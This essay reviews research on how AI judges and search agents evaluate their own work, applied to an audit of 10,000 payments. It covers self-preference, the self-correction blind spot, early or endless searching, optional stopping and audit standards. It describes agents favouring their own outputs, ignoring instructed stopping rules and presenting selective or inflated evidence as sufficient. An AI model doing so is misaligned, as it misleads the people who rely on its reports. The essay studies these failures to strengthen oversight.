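Self-preference concerns how a model treats its own work compared with someone else's, whereas self-attribution bias concerns how it treats the same work in different conversations. The usual starting point for self-preference is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections and gathered summaries written by people, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model then compared two unlabeled summaries of an article, one of them its own, and chose the better one. In a separate test, it had to identify which one it had written.

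The models favored their own summaries more than the other judges did, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5 percent accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles, which raised their accuracy above 90 percent. Across the trained and untrained versions, a model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it. When they swapped the labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labeled as their own in one collection but showed no clear change in the other. Llama 2 showed no clear change.

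A model may also favor its own writing without recognizing it as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models gave higher ratings than human judges did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is easy for the model to predict, whoever had written it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a preference for low-perplexity text would look like a preference for its own.

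A model's preference for its own answers may also be deserved. According to Chae and colleagues' summary, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but that much of this preference reflects the better quality of those answers. Later studies have therefore focused on cases where the model's own answer is worse than the alternative.

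*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests another explanation for why models choose their own wrong answers. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard and may choose between two answers almost at random, so it will choose its own fairly often without favoring it. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the judge again. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. In 37,448 comparisons, an average of 10.4 percent of the originally measured preference remained, and 44 percent of the experiments showed no self-preference or the opposite.

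News summaries were one of the cases in which the control reversed the preference. Without it, GPT-4 put a probability of nearly 50 percent on its own inferior summaries. With the control, GPT-4 favored other models' inferior summaries over its own by about 18 points in one collection and 23 in the other. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, still showed a 20-point preference for its own answers.

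Newer experiments still find self-preference, even in tasks with little room for taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests and compared the verdicts with the real results. Most models were more likely to wrongly say that code would pass a test when the code was their own. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. But 97 percent of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio rests on few mistakes, and the rare failures in GPT-5's code may be harder to spot than those in weaker models' code. In a simpler task, checking whether a response had followed instructions such as avoiding commas, only two models showed a statistically clear preference for their own responses, and more reasoning did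 not reduce it.

This experiment is the closest of the self-preference studies to an audit, because the judge decides whether one item meets one criterion. The payments agent does the same when it decides, without a rival answer to compare, whether an invoice has a valid approval.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Every model answered each question and then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the average rank the other seven models gave those answers. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the average difference by only 0.09 places, so the preference did not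 depend on having that information.

The size and even the direction of the effect depended on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet it ranked them above 94 percent of the competing answers. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper came out, so the other seven judges may have been wrong in some of these disagreements.

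In the part of their study without labels, Chae and colleagues found that models did not favor their own choices overall once they controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The selections contained no sentences written by the models, so self-preference may depend largely on style. If so, it will probably affect a judge that reads an agent's written report more than one that compares dates in a ledger.

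### The self-correction blind spot

The experiments above asked a model for a judgment. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct an error without being asked. Tsui placed the same wrong statement, such as an incorrect answer to a simple sum, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, and let the model continue. A model that corrects the user's error evidently has the knowledge to correct its own.

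The blind spot measures how much the model's success falls when the error is in its own response:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's response ÷ success with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80 percent of cases after a user's error, but in only 20 percent after the same error in its own response, has a blind spot of 75 percent. The average across 14 openly available models without built-in reasoning was 64.5 percent. The blind spot appeared in all the test material, from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

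Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. Tsui traced the problem to training. Most training examples for ordinary chat models contain no correction words such as "wait" or "however", whereas examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. When Tsui trained one model on 5,306 examples with this kind of reasoning, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Models trained to reason before they answer had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning that they corrected their own errors more often than the user's.

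Tsui planted the errors behind the headline figure, so it does not show how often models miss their own mistakes in practice. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them into a user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. This is the minimum share they could have caught, and they may have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the others. For example, an agent that doesn't know an approval can come after the payment will not learn this when the mistake appears to be someone else's.

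For agents built on reasoning models, the blind spot is probably a smaller concern than self-attribution bias. The kind of training that nearly removed the blind spot does not seem to remove this bias, since Khullar and colleagues found it in reasoning models too.

### When the work is an evidence search

These experiments test how models judge finished work such as patches, summaries and answers. They do not test how a model judges whether its own search has found enough evidence. A direct test would ask an agent, in its original conversation, whether the evidence it gathered is sufficient, then give the record of that search to the same model in a fresh context and ask again. Few studies use a design close to this.

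*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. Agents answered questions by searching small collections of text, and in some runs the researchers made the search tool return paragraphs that belonged to other questions. After each search, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the latest result was useful, so that the question would not influence the real search. The agents correctly judged a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Most models also recognized a relevant paragraph in at least 77 percent of cases, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

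Yet most of the agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. Otherwise they usually went on until they ran out of steps. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, whereas on its own it had answered only one. The agents were not lenient toward their search results, but the test made these easy to reject, since a paragraph about an unrelated subject is much easier to reject than a list of 9,640 approvals without a check of the dates.

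Agents can also stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier test called SeekBench, in which search agents answered before they had gathered enough evidence in 76.5 percent of runs. Those agents had learned to search through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. The figure does not show whether they would have judged another agent's search more strictly than their own.

*DualStake* (2026) describes a method in which a search agent reports its confidence after its last search and again after writing its answer. The agent has the same evidence both times, so a rise in confidence would suggest that committing to an answer had made the evidence seem stronger.

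There is also some evidence that a judge can reinterpret its own findings while the findings stay the same. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges with web tools checked other agents' work, and some of them first saw a planted note that attributed a verdict to an expert. In some cases, the judge kept the same evidence as before but read it less favorably, to fit the note. That pressure came from outside, whereas an agent that has already reported eight deviations returns to the evidence with its own earlier verdict in view.

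## Setting how much evidence is enough and when to stop

If someone decides in advance how much evidence is enough, an agent that has already reached a verdict has less room to read its evidence generously. For a claim about many similar items, such as 10,000 payments, that threshold can be a number. To set it, the people who will rely on the conclusion have to choose the tolerable deviation rate and how much risk they will accept of passing a control whose real deviation rate is that high.

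An agent can query the whole ledger, but a query tests only what the database records. To find out whether the approver had authority, or whether an e-mail shows agreement to the payment, someone has to open the documents. That is slow enough that both people and agents usually work from a sample. People who check the agent's matches against the original records also work from samples.

### How many payments to check

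Suppose the tolerable rate is 5 percent and the company's real rate is exactly 5 percent. A randomly chosen payment is proper with probability 0.95, so n randomly chosen payments are all proper with probability 0.95ⁿ. (This treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the 10,000.) An auditor who accepts the control only if the sample contains no deviations wants that probability to be no higher than the accepted risk:

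(1 − rate)ⁿ ≤ risk

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − rate), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(risk) ÷ ln(1 − rate)

With a 5 percent risk and a 5 percent tolerable rate, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 payments. If the real rate is above 5 percent, a clean sample is even less likely, so the risk is highest at the tolerable rate.

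The formula assumes that whoever reads the documents recognizes every deviation. Suppose the agent notices only 70 percent of them. It then sees deviations at a rate of 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5 percent, and the chance that 59 payments all look proper rises from 4.8 percent to 12.2 percent. To bring the risk back to 5 percent, the agent has to check ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.965) payments, which rounds up to 85. The same correction works for other rates:

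| Tolerable deviation rate | Sample if the agent notices every deviation | Sample if it notices 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 42 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 85 |
| 2 percent | 149 | 213 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,279 |

All these samples carry a risk of at most 5 percent and allow no deviations. The bottom row is more typical of audits of AI models. A developer who wants to claim that a model deceives its users in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations needs about 3,000 test conversations with no deception found, or over 4,000 if the judge model misses 30 percent of deceptions. The claim covers only conversations like the ones in the test.

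The correction works if the agent misses deviations at random, but not if it always misses the same kind. An agent that treats the status "approved" as proof may catch every missing approval and no late ones, and its average detection rate could still be 70 percent. But its detection rate for late approvals is zero, so the formula divides by ln(1), which is also zero, and no sample is large enough, not even all 10,000 payments. The operator therefore needs to measure a detection rate for each important kind of deviation by testing the agent on payments with known errors.

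### Why a failed test cannot simply continue

Even well-run companies often fail a test that allows no deviations in a sample of 59. If the real deviation rate is 1 percent, far below the tolerable rate, the sample still contains at least one deviation 45 percent of the time. An agent that finds one could reasonably suspect bad luck and decide to look at more payments.

Auditors can choose larger samples that allow some deviations. At a tolerable rate of 5 percent, a sample of 93 with at most one deviation has a risk of 5.0 percent, and so does a sample of 124 with at most two. Each test is valid if the auditor chose it before seeing any results. But suppose the agent starts with a sample of 59, extends it to 93 if it finds a deviation, and extends it again to 124 if it finds more than one. The agent accepts the control as soon as the control passes any of the three tests.

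If 10,000 companies each had a real deviation rate of 5 percent, 485 of them would pass by luck when the auditor tested 59 payments. Another 263 would have one deviation in the first 59 payments and none in the next 34, so they would pass at 93. Extending the sample to 124 payments would let another 178 pass. The risk of accepting a bad control would rise from 4.8 percent to 7.5 percent and then to 9.3 percent, almost double what the auditor intended, because only the companies that failed are tested further and each extension gives them another chance to pass.

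Statisticians call this optional stopping. It is hard to spot afterwards because the agent can truthfully report that it checked 124 payments and found two deviations, which is within the limit for a sample of that size. Only a plan written before the search, or a record of when the agent looked at its results, would reveal the two earlier failures. Agents are prone to this mistake because they ordinarily decide after each result whether they have enough evidence.

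An agent could also raise the tolerable rate. With two deviations in 59 payments, the agent can conclude only that the real rate is below about 10.3 percent, at the same 5 percent risk. If it can set the tolerable rate after seeing the sample, it can decide that 11 percent is acceptable for this kind of control and probably find a plausible reason.

The simplest remedy is to start with a larger sample. An auditor who plans to check 124 payments and allow two deviations will pass a company with a real deviation rate of 1 percent about 87 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the sample of 59. The risk of accepting a bad control stays at 5 percent. An auditor who would rather start small can plan the extension in advance and make both stages stricter. For example, the auditor could accept the control if the first 69 payments contain no deviations, and otherwise extend the sample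 to 101 payments and allow one deviation in total. The total risk of accepting a bad control under this plan is 4.9 percent.

The agent can still investigate further after a sample fails. ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of the deviations they find. If one clerk entered all the late approvals, the agent should look at everything that clerk handled. The findings may explain the failure and show where the damage is, but they do not turn the failed sample into a pass. Looking further after a pass does not make a wrong pass more likely, as long as the new results can only count against the control.

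### A test that can stop after any payment

Sometimes the auditor does want to decide as the evidence comes in, because each document is expensive to obtain or because an obviously bad control should fail quickly. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for this purpose, the sequential probability ratio test. The auditor has to name two deviation rates in advance, one that should pass, say 1 percent, and one that should fail, here the tolerable rate of 5 percent. After each payment, the agent calculates how much more likely its results so far would be at the higher rate than at the lower one:

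ratio = (0.05 ÷ 0.01)ᵈ × (0.95 ÷ 0.99)ᶜ

Here d is the number of deviations so far and c is the number of proper payments. Each deviation multiplies the ratio by 5, and each proper payment multiplies it by about 0.96.

The stopping thresholds depend on the accepted risks of failing a company whose rate is 1 percent (α) and of passing one whose rate is 5 percent (β). The agent accepts the control when the ratio falls to β ÷ (1 − α) or below, rejects it when the ratio reaches (1 − β) ÷ α or above, and otherwise checks another payment. If both risks are 5 percent, the thresholds are 1/19 and 19.

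The agent accepts the control after testing 72 payments with no deviations, 112 with one or 152 with two, so each deviation adds 40 payments to the test. It rejects the control if it finds two deviations in the first eight payments, three in the first 48 or four in the first 88.

Repeated looks do not inflate the risk of wrongly accepting the control here. The agent accepts the control only when its results are at least 19 times as likely at a 1 percent rate as at a 5 percent rate. At the 1 percent rate, the probabilities of all the sequences of results that end in acceptance cannot add up to more than 1, so at the 5 percent rate they cannot add up to more than 1/19, or 5.3 percent, however long the search lasts. The risk can slightly exceed the intended 5 percent because Wald's thresholds are approximations.

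Because the auditor can stop at any point, a company with no deviations has to show 72 clean payments instead of 59. If the real rate lies between 1 and 5 percent, the test may run for a long time, so the auditor should set a maximum and treat reaching it as a failure to accept. The correction for missed deviations still applies. If the agent notices only 70 percent of them, the test should use rates of 0.7 and 3.5 percent, which raises the shortest passing sample from 72 to 103. The payments also have to come in random order, and the surrounding program should draw them, because an agent that chooses which one to open next can favor the easy ones.

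### Whether a model can tell that evidence is missing

A sample size specifies how many items to examine, but an agent can examine that many and still lack a whole kind of evidence, such as the dates of the approvals. The agent has to recognize for itself that it can't answer the question with the evidence it has.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a testable definition of when text is sufficient to answer a question. Text is sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The definition does not consider whether the source should be believed, so sufficient text may support a false answer.

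Under this definition, whether the evidence about the payments is sufficient depends on how the question is worded. A list of entries marked "approved" is enough to establish that each payment has an approval, but not that a manager approved each one before the money left the account. Whoever judges sufficiency should therefore work from the claim's original wording rather than the agent's plan, which may have replaced the second question with the first.

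When Joren and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro only whether a text was sufficient to answer a question, and gave it one worked example, it agreed with human labels in 93 percent of 115 difficult cases, compared with 87 percent without the example. Models did much worse when they had to answer the question itself and decline if they could not. They often gave a wrong answer when the text was insufficient, and they were less likely to decline when given text than when given none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 percent of questions without any text and 52 percent with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100 percent to 19 percent. Some of that drop is desirable, since the text often did contain the answer, but the researchers suspect that the mere presence of text also makes a model more confident.

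The models answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of the cases with insufficient text, because they already knew the answer, guessed between two options or filled a gap from memory. An audit that reaches a true conclusion in this way still fails, because it gives the reader no more reason to believe the conclusion than they had before.

These models are from 2024, but a later study with a wider range of models found a similar pattern. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer because they concerned the future, rested on a false assumption or left out something essential. Access to a search tool raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined from 54.7 to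 47.7 percent. One small model, Hermes3-3B, caused much of that fall, and without it the average drops by only about 2.5 points. So for most of the models, search did little harm to their ability to decline but did not improve it, and they still answered about half of the unanswerable questions.

As the researchers raised the maximum number of searches for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions leveled off after about seven searches, and it declined fewer and fewer of the unanswerable ones. The models were weakest on questions that left out something essential, declining only 22 percent of them with search. This category is the closest to an audit claim that does not define "proper approval".

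The models declined more often when the search results contained a statement that the answer was unknown. Company records rarely include such statements, but an operator can set up the search tool to add them. For example, instead of returning an empty list, the tool could report that it searched all approvals from January to December and that the approval table has no date field.

Newer models differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions from business, law, health, science and other fields, and lets them decline to answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that guessed whenever it did not know would therefore score close to 100 percent.

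Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Knowing more does not make a model guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, while Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but a share of correct answers 10 percentage points below Carbon's.

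This benchmark tests memory, with no documents to search, and a model that guesses at a half-remembered fact may still detect that a ledger has no dates. But the figures do show that an operator can't assume a strong model will be willing to decline. Before relying on a model as a judge, the operator should give it some claims for which the necessary records are missing and count how often it reports that they are missing.

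### Searches that stop too early or run too long

*CAVEAT* (2026) examined agents that shop online, where the right choice may be far down the list of results. It reports that agents often bought a product that met the buyer's requirements after comparing only a few options near the top. In the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, and every time it had stopped on page 1 of 88. Agents frequently said they had searched enough, whether or not they had chosen well, so the statement was weak evidence of a good choice. An auditing agent could similarly stop at the first document that seems to support an approval. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) also found early stopping, mainly in systems that their developers had not optimized for long research tasks.

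Training can also push agents to search more than they need to. *SAAS* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a search agent by rewarding only its final answers. Searching often improved the answer, and the reward did not reflect whether a particular search was necessary. The share of redundant search steps rose throughout training and approached 50 percent.

The evidence suggests that the number of searches is a poor measure of whether an agent has enough evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents that had worked on the same 830 questions. When only some agents answered a question correctly, those agents had made 14 fewer searches on average than the others, and their share of the key evidence was 54 percentage points higher. On the 366 questions where only some agents found any of the key evidence, those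 agents answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, and the others 2.2 percent. A high search count is often a sign of trouble because an agent that cannot find the right document keeps looking. The long search itself probably does not cause the wrong answer. *DoGBench* cites another study, CaRT, which found that models may use the number of turns as a stopping rule instead of checking whether they have the decisive fact.

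Writing a stopping rule into an agent's instructions may not make the agent follow it. Zhang and colleagues, whose agents recognized useless search results but kept searching anyway, instructed them to answer after five useless results in a row. The agents followed the rule partly or not at all, and showing them a running count of useless results did not make them stop at five. Telling the smaller models their step limit led most of them to wait until the last step to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit from eight steps to 16, those models used about twice as many searches without getting more answers right.

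The rule worked when the surrounding program enforced it. After the fifth useless result, the program removed every option except giving an answer. With this enforcement, all the models did better when the search tool was failing. Across a mix of working and failing tools, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1 to 59.8 percent. Stronger agents may need less enforcement, since most of the models in the study were small and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted. Still, a threshold is safer in the program than in the instructions, because the agent cannot reinterpret it halfway through the search.

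The rule needs one change before it could be used in an audit. Zhang and colleagues forced the agents to answer, from memory if necessary, and scored them on whether they were right. An auditing agent that reaches its limit should instead report that it could not obtain the evidence.

Developers have also tried giving the decision to stop to a separate component. In the system that *Harness-Search* (2026) describes, the searching agent can only propose to stop. A component called the Summary Auditor then tries to write an answer from the evidence collected so far and checks whether the evidence is complete, supports the answer and fits together. If not, it names what is missing and sends the agent back to search. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, the agent that analyzes the evidence also makes every decision to stop,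 though the system is designed to recognize when a question cannot be answered reliably and to say so.

Trying to write the conclusion helps expose gaps, since a sentence such as "a manager approved each payment before it left the account" needs a date to support it. But the Summary Auditor sees only the evidence the system kept, so it can notice that a step in the argument lacks support, but not that the agent discarded a document contradicting that step. If the auditor sends the agent back for more evidence only when the answer is unwelcome, that is a form of optional stopping. For claims about rates, the plan has to cover these extra rounds too.

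### The stand-back evaluation

Auditors do a similar check, called a stand-back, near the end of an audit. They stop gathering evidence and consider whether all they have is enough. ISA 330 currently requires an overall conclusion on this. According to AUASB, the August 2026 draft would split the work in two. Under paragraph 31 of the draft, auditors would evaluate whether their procedures for responding to assessed risks produced sufficient and appropriate evidence. The overall conclusion, which covers all the audit evidence, would move to ISA 700, the standard on forming an opinion.

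In the payments case, an auditor may have identified a risk that staff pay invented suppliers. Under the draft's new evaluation, the auditor would judge whether the test of approvals and any related tests address that risk. The approvals could all be in order and still provide little evidence about it if the managers who approve payments never check that a supplier exists. To reach the overall conclusion under ISA 700, the auditor would then consider this evidence together with the rest, including anything learned while counting stock or reading board minutes.

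The revised fraud standard already contains a similar step. IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that before concluding an audit, auditors must evaluate whether their assessment of the fraud risks is still appropriate and whether they have enough evidence to respond to those risks. The number of payments to check depended on an initial risk assessment, so if the search turned up signs of forgery, a sample size chosen for honest mistakes is out of date.

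The IAASB intends stronger stand-back and documentation requirements to make up for the direct tests it proposes to drop. This may work for human auditors who have a manager and a partner looking at the same file. It is less convincing for an agent that performs the stand-back on its own work in the same conversation.

A more useful stand-back for an agent would start a fresh context with the original claim, the assessed risks, the threshold and the search log. Before seeing the agent's conclusion, the judge can list the evidence the claim requires and compare it with what the agent obtained. For the payments, even a short list would probably include the approval date. The standard-setters seem open to this use of AI. IAASB's *Audit Evidence and Risk Response* includes among the aims of its revision helping auditors use technology both to obtain evidence and to evaluate whether it is sufficient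 and appropriate.

### What an auditor can report when evidence falls short

If the stand-back shows a gap, the existing ISA 330 requires auditors to try to obtain more evidence. This does not conflict with the warning about optional stopping. Missing approval dates, for example, are a gap whatever the results look like. The warning applies when a complete sample has too many deviations and the auditor enlarges it in the hope of a better rate.

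Sometimes the evidence is not available at any price. A fire may have destroyed the records, or the company may refuse access. ISA 705, the standard on modified opinions, then makes the outcome depend on how far the possible errors could reach:

- If they could be material but are confined to particular items, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. It states that the accounts are sound except for the possible effects of the matter that the auditor could not examine.
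- If they could be both material and pervasive, meaning that they might affect much of the accounts or something fundamental to understanding them, the auditor gives a disclaimer of opinion. It states that the auditor was unable to obtain enough evidence and expresses no opinion on the accounts.

Auditors who have enough evidence and find that the accounts are wrong give a qualified opinion if the misstatement is limited to part of the accounts, and an adverse opinion if it is pervasive. Unlike a disclaimer, an adverse opinion is therefore a judgment against the company.

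An AI agent needs to make the same distinctions in its reports. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 payments came from a branch whose approval system has lost its data. The agent can report on the other 9,600 and state that it reached no conclusion on the 400, giving their total value so that the audit committee can judge how much the gap matters. If neither the approval system nor any other record has approval dates for any of the payments, the agent should decline to reach any conclusion on the claim. If it compares the dates and finds 308 late or missing approvals, it should report them and compare their rate with the tolerable rate.

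Operators have to make declining to give an opinion a realistic option as well as a permitted one. People who commission an audit want an answer, and a developer who scores an agent by how many audits it completes will teach it not to decline. Human auditors face similar pressure, because they may lose a client by disclaiming an opinion. The pressure is easier to relieve for an agent, because the operator can count a justified refusal as a success in testing.

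### Questions without a sampling formula

Much of an auditor's work requires judgment rather than counting deviations. They may have to decide whether the company can pay its debts over the next year, whether its estimate of unpaid customer bills is reasonable, or whether a manager's explanation is believable. There is no population of similar items to draw a sample of 59 from, and an experienced auditor might object that a threshold fixed in advance would only look precise.

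Calculating a sample size for the question of whether a bank will renew a loan would be meaningless. An auditor can calculate one for testing payments, but the formula doesn't supply the tolerable error rate. Someone has to decide that 5 percent is acceptable and 6 percent is not, and two competent auditors may disagree.

Auditors can decide what would satisfy them before they look, even where they cannot calculate it. The draft of ISA 520 would require this when they use analytical procedures to detect misstatements. According to the AUASB, they would have to form an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement and set a threshold for the difference they would accept without further investigation. That threshold must not exceed performance materiality, an amount set below the materiality level to leave room for undetected errors.

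Suppose a company paid its suppliers $40 million last year, and this year it bought 5 percent more goods at prices 2 percent higher. The auditor expects payments of about $42.8 million and decides to investigate any difference above $0.5 million. The ledger shows $44.1 million, nearly $1.3 million more than expected, so the agent has to investigate. Setting the threshold at $0.5 million took judgment, but because the auditor set it beforehand, the agent cannot look at the difference, think of a plausible reason such as higher freight costs, and decide that the difference is normal.

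For the question about the company's debts, the threshold can be a list that the auditor writes before the search. The list requires the agent to obtain the loan agreements, the cash forecast, a comparison of last year's forecast with what happened, and the bank's written reply about renewing the loan. The auditor also writes down which findings would change the conclusion, and that the agent must report that it cannot conclude if it doesn't have the bank's reply. The list may leave something out, and another auditor might have written a different one, but a reviewer can examine and challenge it. A reviewer can hardly do that with an agent's later statement that it had enough evidence. The list should also name the kinds of evidence that would count against the expected answer, because otherwise the agent could complete it by collecting only supporting documents.

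Fixed thresholds can also do harm if an agent follows them too literally. The plan allows two deviations in a sample of 124, so one forged invoice is within the limit, but no sensible auditor would accept the control. Forgery suggests that someone is hiding something, so the original risk assessment no longer holds. The agent should be free to raise the evidence threshold during the search or to stop and call in a person. Lowering it should require the agreement of someone who did not carry out the search and a written reason that mentions the results known at the time.

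## Searching for evidence against the expected answer

An agent can obtain every document on a list and still compile a one-sided file, because it writes the queries and decides which results to open and report. The value of a favorable document therefore depends on how the agent found and selected it.

### What three favorable documents are worth

Suppose the claim is that managers look at invoices before approving them, and the evidence is e-mail threads about individual payments. A thread is favorable if the manager questioned or corrected something. Each thread is favorable with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, since even careless managers sometimes ask a question. For simplicity, the threads are independent.

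An agent draws three threads at random and all three are favorable. Each one multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75, so together they multiply the odds by 1.75³, or about 5.4. If the odds were even before the draw, the claim is now 84 percent likely to be true.

Now suppose the agent read ten threads and reported three favorable ones, as it would have done whenever it found three. A reader who knows this has learned only that at least three of the ten were favorable. With p as the probability that a thread is favorable, the chance of that is one minus the chances of finding none, one or two:

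1 − [(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸]

This comes to 0.998 if the claim is true and 0.833 if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.2, which raises even odds to a probability of only 55 percent. The more the agent reads before it picks three threads, the less they are worth:

| Threads read | Three favorable ones multiply the odds by | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
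| 3 | 5.4 | 84 percent |
| 5 | 2.6 | 73 percent |
| 10 | 1.2 | 55 percent |
| 20 | 1.004 | 50 percent |

This can happen without the agent misreporting anything, because the reader doesn't see the other seven threads. An unfavorable thread multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or one half. If all seven were unfavorable, the probability that the claim is true would be 4 percent. If four of the seven were favorable, it would be 86 percent. The report would contain the same three threads in both cases.

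### Two accounts of professional skepticism

Auditing researchers disagree about what a skeptical auditor should assume at the start. Under the neutral view, which the accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt set out in 2010, skeptical auditors presume neither honesty nor dishonesty and put off a conclusion until the evidence sufficiently supports one explanation over the others. Under presumptive doubt, auditors assume some error or dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise. Mark Nelson's 2009 review of the research leans toward presumptive doubt.

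The e-mail threads can illustrate how much the two accounts differ. Suppose an auditor accepts the claim once its probability reaches 95 percent and rejects it once the probability falls to 5 percent. A neutral auditor, who starts from even odds, accepts after six favorable threads in a row and rejects after five unfavorable ones. An auditor who starts at 20 percent needs eight favorable threads to accept and only three unfavorable ones to reject.

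A neutral gatherer would put equal effort into queries that could support the claim and queries that could contradict it. A doubting gatherer would start with the ways the claim could fail and search longer before accepting it. But doubt alone does not correct for selective counting. A gatherer that starts out 20 percent confident in the claim but counts only favorable threads still reaches 95 percent after eight of them.

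An auditor has good reason to be skeptical when gathering evidence. The company supplies most of the records and explanations, and its managers want the auditor to accept them, so searching equally hard for evidence on both sides may still produce a file that favors the company's claim. But an auditor that presumes the claim is false can make the opposite mistake and collect only unfavorable evidence. An AI agent should probably search hard for failures, then weigh everything it found from a neutral starting point.

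Researchers often measure skepticism in a way that better fits presumptive doubt. According to Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, the common measures are higher risk assessments and a greater demand for evidence. An agent that objected to every payment would score very high on both.

### The draft rule on unbiased responses

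The August 2026 draft of ISA 330 restricts how auditors search for evidence, but not what they assume at the start. According to AUASB's summary of paragraph 8, auditors must respond to the risks they have assessed without bias toward obtaining corroborating evidence or excluding contradictory evidence.

The IAASB has used this rule before in narrower settings. IAASB (2019) explained it as part of the standards on accounting estimates (ISA 540) and on identifying risks (ISA 315). IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) describes two more uses. In audits of periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, auditors will have to design their fraud procedures without favoring evidence that supports management's assertions, and give an unbiased evaluation of management's view that the company can stay in business. The draft of ISA 330 would extend the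 rule to the auditor's responses to assessed risks in general.

The board's guidance in the going concern standard is that the rule does not require auditors to look for every possible source of evidence, though they may have to use sources both inside and outside the company. The board also deleted from the fraud standard a phrase about the auditor's past experience of management's honesty, because it worried that such reminders could weaken skepticism. The deletion does not tell auditors to presume that management is dishonest.

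An agent can break the rule with a single query. If it searches the ledger for payments marked "approved" and reads some of them, it will never open an unapproved payment. The board's staff expect automated tools to help auditors challenge management's assertions, for example by finding unusual trends in large data sets, but the tools do not replace the auditor's skepticism. The person who signs therefore has to know which searches the agent ran.

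### How models test their own guesses

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the standard test of one-sided searching in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and they tried to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each set fit. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed 8, 10, 12, which fit. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so every set that fit the guess also fit the rule, and people could only discover their mistake by proposing a set that didn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

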